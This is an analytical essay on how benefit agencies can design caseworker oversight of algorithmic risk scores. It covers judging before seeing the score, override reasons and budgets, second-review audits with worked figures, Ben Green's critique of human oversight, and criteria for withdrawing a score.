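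Social Security Scotland automates a benefit decision only if it favours the claimant. For the Scottish Child Payment, a computer checks the claim against the award criteria and makes the award if it meets them. This involves no prediction, but an agency could also limit automated decisions based on a score to those that favour the claimant. A California bill, SB 1248, would set a weaker limit. According to the Legislature's analysis, automated output could count towards refusing a benefit but generally could not be the sole basis for refusal. In New Zealand, the law lets the ministry automate any benefit decision, according to CCS Disability Action's *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives*. The ministry's standard, published in the New Zealand Gazette, requires it to give people a way to challenge automated decisions.

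Approving easy claims automatically can still affect how caseworkers judge the rest. Suppose officials would approve 600 of 1,000 claims, and the software approves 300 easy ones, 294 of which officials would have approved. Of the remaining 700 claims, officials would approve 306, or 44%. Caseworkers who used to approve most claims now refuse most, and may become stricter even though no claim has become weaker. *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, on the immigration lawyer's site Meurrens on Immigration, suggests that officers may also be swayed by knowing how the software sorted a file. The agency can hide this information from caseworkers, but it should tell claimants. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that applicants who were refused or kept waiting often couldn't tell whether automated sorting had affected them.

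The agency also needs to re-decide a random sample of the automatic approvals, because nobody appeals against an award.

### Judging before seeing the score

The warehouse worker's score of 60% would send her claim to a caseworker, who could see the score immediately or only after forming a view. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested both orders with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Some saw the AI's estimates along with the X-ray, while others had to record a provisional diagnosis first.

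The radiologists who judged first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their provisional diagnosis. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's second opinion. Judging first took no longer overall. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but those who saw its output at the start gained only slightly because they followed its mistakes too.

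Fogliato and colleagues summarise earlier experiments, which mostly used laypeople and had mixed results. One found that judging before seeing the advice slightly improved predictions, one found no difference, and one found that people relied less on wrong advice. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes the same trade-off, in which judging first protects people from bad advice but experts then make less use of good advice.

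The better order therefore depends on who is usually right when the caseworker and the score disagree. An agency can measure this only if it records the caseworker's view before showing the score. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments, found that about 90% of them collect a judgement before giving the advice, and a few of those measure accuracy on the cases where the two differ. Suppose a caseworker's first view differs from the score's recommendation on 100 claims and is right on 60 of them. Seeing the score helped if the final decision was right on 70 of those claims, and did harm if it was right on only 50.

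For entitlements, the better default seems to be for caseworkers to judge the case before they see the score, so that it doesn't influence how they first read the evidence. The agency can let them see the score first if its records show that they are ignoring good advice.

### What the screen shows

A rank such as 12 out of 20 is easy to misread. The Douglas County teams treated a 12 as neutral without checking what level of risk it stood for. A percentage avoids this problem, but adding a range can mislead in another way. If the 60% comes from 2,500 similar claims, the range is 58% to 62%. This describes only how precisely the agency knows the group's average, but it can look like near-certainty about the warehouse worker. "Officials approved 60 of every 100 similar claims" is harder to misunderstand because it also reminds readers of the 40 that officials refused. No trial seems to have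 compared these formats in a benefits office.

Displaying a model's confidence helped people judge when to trust it in an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, cited in *First Impressions* (2026). But people may still follow a model when its confidence is low. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Showing people its top two answers raised their accuracy by 17 points on the questions it got right. The gain was 5 points on the questions it got wrong, which could be chance, and people who saw the AI's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not. An agency could reasonably show no score when the model is that unsure.

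The screen should also list what the model leaves out. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reported that screening staff didn't know which data their tool used, and that some reran it with slightly different details to see what changed the score. If the list also gives the dates of the past claims behind the figure, such as "Based on claims decided from January 2024 to December 2025", a caseworker can see that the figure predates a rule change in the spring.

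### Reasons for agreeing

When staff must give a written reason only for departing from the algorithm's result, as in Poland's job centres, agreeing with it is quicker. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) identifies badly aligned incentives as a systemic cause of over-reliance. Time pressure adds to this, since research cited by Schechtman and colleagues found that people relied on algorithms when they had to decide quickly.

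An agency could ask caseworkers for reasons whether they follow a recommendation or depart from it. Both choices would then take the same effort, and the added time need not be large. If a caseworker departs from 5 of 20 recommendations a day and spends 15 minutes justifying each departure, that takes 75 minutes. Spending five minutes on a reason for every claim would take 100 minutes. For an extra 25 minutes a day, every refused claimant would get an explanation they could challenge.

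The reason staff give for a decision has to name a legal criterion and the evidence for it, such as "specialist's letter of 3 March: cannot stand for more than ten minutes". "Agree with score" would not count. Staff who are short of time may paste in stock phrases, so the agency should check some reasons against the files.

There is little direct evidence. *First Impressions* cites a study of diabetes prediction in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. Guided reflection resembles writing a reason, but the study didn't compare the effects of giving reasons for agreeing and giving reasons for disagreeing.

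### Supervisor approval

Requiring a supervisor to approve each override can catch careless ones, but it also discourages good ones. In the early years of Allegheny County's software, supervisors overrode about a quarter of the investigations it had marked as mandatory. The county didn't compare this arrangement with letting caseworkers override alone, so the figure doesn't show whether supervisors' approval improved decisions. The Colorado trial by Grimon and Mills also gives little reason to push staff towards the score.

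For an entitlement, it makes more sense to require a supervisor's approval based on the harm a decision could do. A supervisor could check refusals, whether or not the software recommended them, while caseworkers approve claims on their own when the evidence is clear. In the warehouse worker's case, a supervisor who reads her letter might prevent a mistaken refusal, but requiring a second signature to approve her claim when the letter meets the legal test would only delay her money.

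### Limits on the number of overrides

An agency could also cap how many overrides each caseworker makes. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, work out how someone should use such a budget. In their model, one place in a housing programme becomes available in each period and two households want it. The standard rule gives it to the household in greater need. The caseworker can override the rule if the other household would gain more, but only *K* times in *T* periods. The best strategy is to override when

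gain from overriding now ≥ value of keeping the override for later

When there are two periods and only one override, saving it for the second period is worth the average gain an override would bring then. That average includes the half of periods in the model when an override would achieve nothing, because the needier household is also the one that would gain more.

If every useful override adds 10 weeks of stable housing, a saved override is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 weeks, so the caseworker should use it at the first useful opportunity. If instead nine in ten useful overrides add 2 weeks and the tenth adds 82, the average is still 10 weeks and a saved override is still worth 5, but the caseworker should pass up a 2-week gain and save the override. In the first period, the caseworker overrides half the time in the first example and 5% of the time in the second.

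Measuring the gains in days instead of weeks would not change any of these choices. Pokharel and colleagues prove this for a broad class of distributions and any number of periods and overrides. How often the ideal caseworker overrides depends on the shape of the distribution of gains, not the size of the gains. Two offices with equally good staff can therefore have very different override rates from one month to the next when a few overrides matter enormously.

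The researchers compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers placed households in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which was scarcer. They had no scoring formula and no cap on overrides. The researchers used a short decision tree, based on 34 facts about each household, to infer the usual practice. They counted departures from it as overrides, which made up 21.3% of placements.

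Overrides varied with the supply of beds. The odds that a caseworker diverted someone from transitional housing to a shelter were 19% lower when about four more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week. The odds of any override were also 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. This could mean that caseworkers limit their overrides each week and use more of them early, but people who had waited all weekend may also have had more unusual needs. Pokharel and colleagues say their data can't separate the two explanations. The study also can't show what an actual cap on overrides would do.

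A limit on the number of overrides might suit training places, because giving a place to one person takes it from another, but it would be indefensible for an entitlement. If a caseworker may make 10 overrides a month and finds 15 entitled people whom the software would refuse, five of them lose money they have a right to. However well the agency manages the limit, it will treat identical people differently depending on how many overrides are left on the day they apply.

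### Second reviews of accepted and overridden claims

To find out whether overrides help, an agency can have experienced staff decide a random sample of claims again. They should see the evidence that was in the file on the day of the original decision, but not the score, the recommendation or the original decision. The agency should sample claims where caseworkers overrode the recommendation separately from those where they followed it. If caseworkers override 10% of recommendations, a simple random sample of 300 claims would contain only about 30 overrides.

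In this hypothetical audit, two offices each decide 2,000 claims and override the algorithm's recommendation on 200 of them. Reviewers re-decide 100 claims from each office where staff overrode the recommendation and 200 where they accepted it.

| | North office | South office |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong decisions among 100 overridden claims | 20 | 70 |
| Wrong decisions among 200 accepted claims | 12 | 24 |
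| Estimated wrong decisions in all 2,000 claims | 40 + 108 = 148 | 140 + 216 = 356 |
| Estimated wrong decisions with no overrides | 160 + 108 = 268 | 60 + 216 = 276 |

The estimates scale each sample up to the whole office. In North, 20% of the sampled overrides were wrong, which suggests 40 errors among all 200 overrides. Of the sampled claims where staff accepted the recommendation, 6% were wrong, which suggests 108 errors among the other 1,800 claims. When the only choices are approval and refusal, every override either corrects a wrong recommendation or replaces a right one with a wrong decision. Without overrides, the 160 claims that North's staff corrected would have been wrong and the 40 they wrongly overrode would have been right.

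The software is about equally accurate in both offices, but North's overrides remove about 120 mistakes and South's add about 80. The sample of overridden claims is enough to show this effect of the overrides, but the agency also needs the accepted claims to find the mistakes that caseworkers let through.

Banning overrides in South would still leave about 276 wrong decisions. The agency should first compare the reasons that staff in the two offices give for overrides. It should also count wrong refusals separately from wrong awards, and have two reviewers decide some of the same claims, because reviewers make mistakes too. At 35 minutes a claim, reviewing 300 claims in each office takes 175 hours per office.

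A staff survey alone isn't enough to check an override procedure. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends judging decision support by people's performance and recovery from errors, as well as their confidence and trust.

### Appeals and override reasons

An agency can use appeal results, which cost nothing extra to collect, to decide which refusals to review. Suppose caseworkers refuse 1,000 claims with scores of 60% to 69%, and 80 of these claimants appeal and 48 win. They also refuse 1,000 claims with scores of 20% to 29%, and 40 of these claimants appeal and 10 win. The success rates are 60% and 25%, so the agency should take more of its next review sample from refusals in the higher band. It can't assume that 60% of the 920 people in that band who didn't appeal would have won, because their claims were never tested on appeal.

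An auditor can also review the cases of everyone affected. Michigan's Auditor General reviewed 22,000 cases that the state had marked as fraudulent under an earlier automated system and found no fraud in 93% of them, according to Michigan Advance's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026).

The agency can learn from override reasons by grouping them and comparing them with the second reviews. If 90 of 200 overrides cite a specialist's letter and reviewers agree with 80 of those, the model probably needs the information in such letters. If overrides that mention one regulation rise from 3 a month to 40, the rule or its interpretation has probably changed, and the central team should measure the effect. Staff also need to see that someone acts on their reasons. Some Allegheny screeners felt that the county discounted their feedback on the tool, and staff who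 feel this way have little incentive to give informative reasons.

The agency should also compare overrides between groups of claimants with similar evidence, because reasons that seem sound individually could hide a pattern across groups. *Man and machine* describes research on sentencing in which race, age, marital status and employment all predicted departures from an algorithm's advice, and Black defendants received longer sentences.

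### Does human oversight give false assurance?

Ben Green, a scholar of public policy, argues that requiring a human overseer can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and found that they rely on people to notice when an algorithm is wrong, which people mostly cannot do. The overseer then makes a flawed tool look safe. Agencies and vendors can avoid responsibility, and frontline staff take the blame for mistakes they had little chance of preventing. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) cites related work by Elish, who calls such people a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

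When asked about safeguards for AI that helps review food-aid cases, Michigan's welfare department told Michigan Advance in 2026 that eligibility staff remain responsible for all case decisions. That makes clear who is accountable, but not whether those staff have the time or information to catch an error.

Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should justify using one at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works. If a tool is too flawed to use without someone to catch its mistakes, the agency should fix it or stop using it.

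Several replies accept much of his diagnosis. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, argue that policymakers should regulate the person and the software as one system, instead of carelessly adding a person. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) groups the conditions under which oversight reduces risk into the design of the technology, the individual overseer and the working environment. Allegheny's staff partly compensated for wrong scores by reading the original records, which is evidence that some overseers catch mistakes.

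*Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) argues that a machine's unreliability justifies human oversight only if the human improves the result. The argument is aimed at people who trust human judgement too readily, but it also supports Green's demand for evidence. It applies equally to his remedy of dropping a flawed tool, which helps claimants only if caseworkers decide better without it.

Green's objection holds against any agency whose only safeguard is that a human makes the final decision. It is weaker when the human has evidence that the model lacks. Reading the warehouse worker's letter is part of deciding her claim, so her caseworker does more than catch the software's errors. But the agency still has to show, through second reviews, that caseworkers read such letters and act on them.

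### When to withdraw the score

Before it sees the audit, the agency should decide what results would make it stop using the score. Otherwise, it will be tempted to explain bad results away. Someone also needs the power to act on the results. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban define oversight as including actual power to suspend or end a system's use.

The most important test is whether caseworkers wrongly refuse more entitled people when they see the score. The agency can hide the score for a random share of claims and have reviewers re-decide samples from both groups. Suppose each sample contains 500 people who qualify, and caseworkers refused 40 (8%) without the score and 65 (13%) with it. The gap is 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4, so the agency should stop showing caseworkers the score, however much time it saves. It might keep using the model to order the queue if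 a separate check shows this does no harm.

The share of claims with a hidden score can affect the test's result. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models judges who follow an algorithm more readily when it advises them on more of their cases. If caseworkers behave the same way, a test that hides half the scores would understate how much they rely on scores in normal use, and hiding a tenth would be more realistic.

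The agency should suspend the score for affected claims, without waiting for a trial, when a rule changes, when a fault corrupts the inputs, or when second reviews show that wrong refusals are clearly more common in one group and the agency can't promptly correct the cause. It should also suspend the score if caseworkers don't have time to read the files, because no override procedure can work without that time.

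Withdrawing a score helps only future claimants. The agency also has to re-decide the claims that caseworkers refused when they followed the score's recommendations, starting with the groups in which reviewers found the most mistakes.
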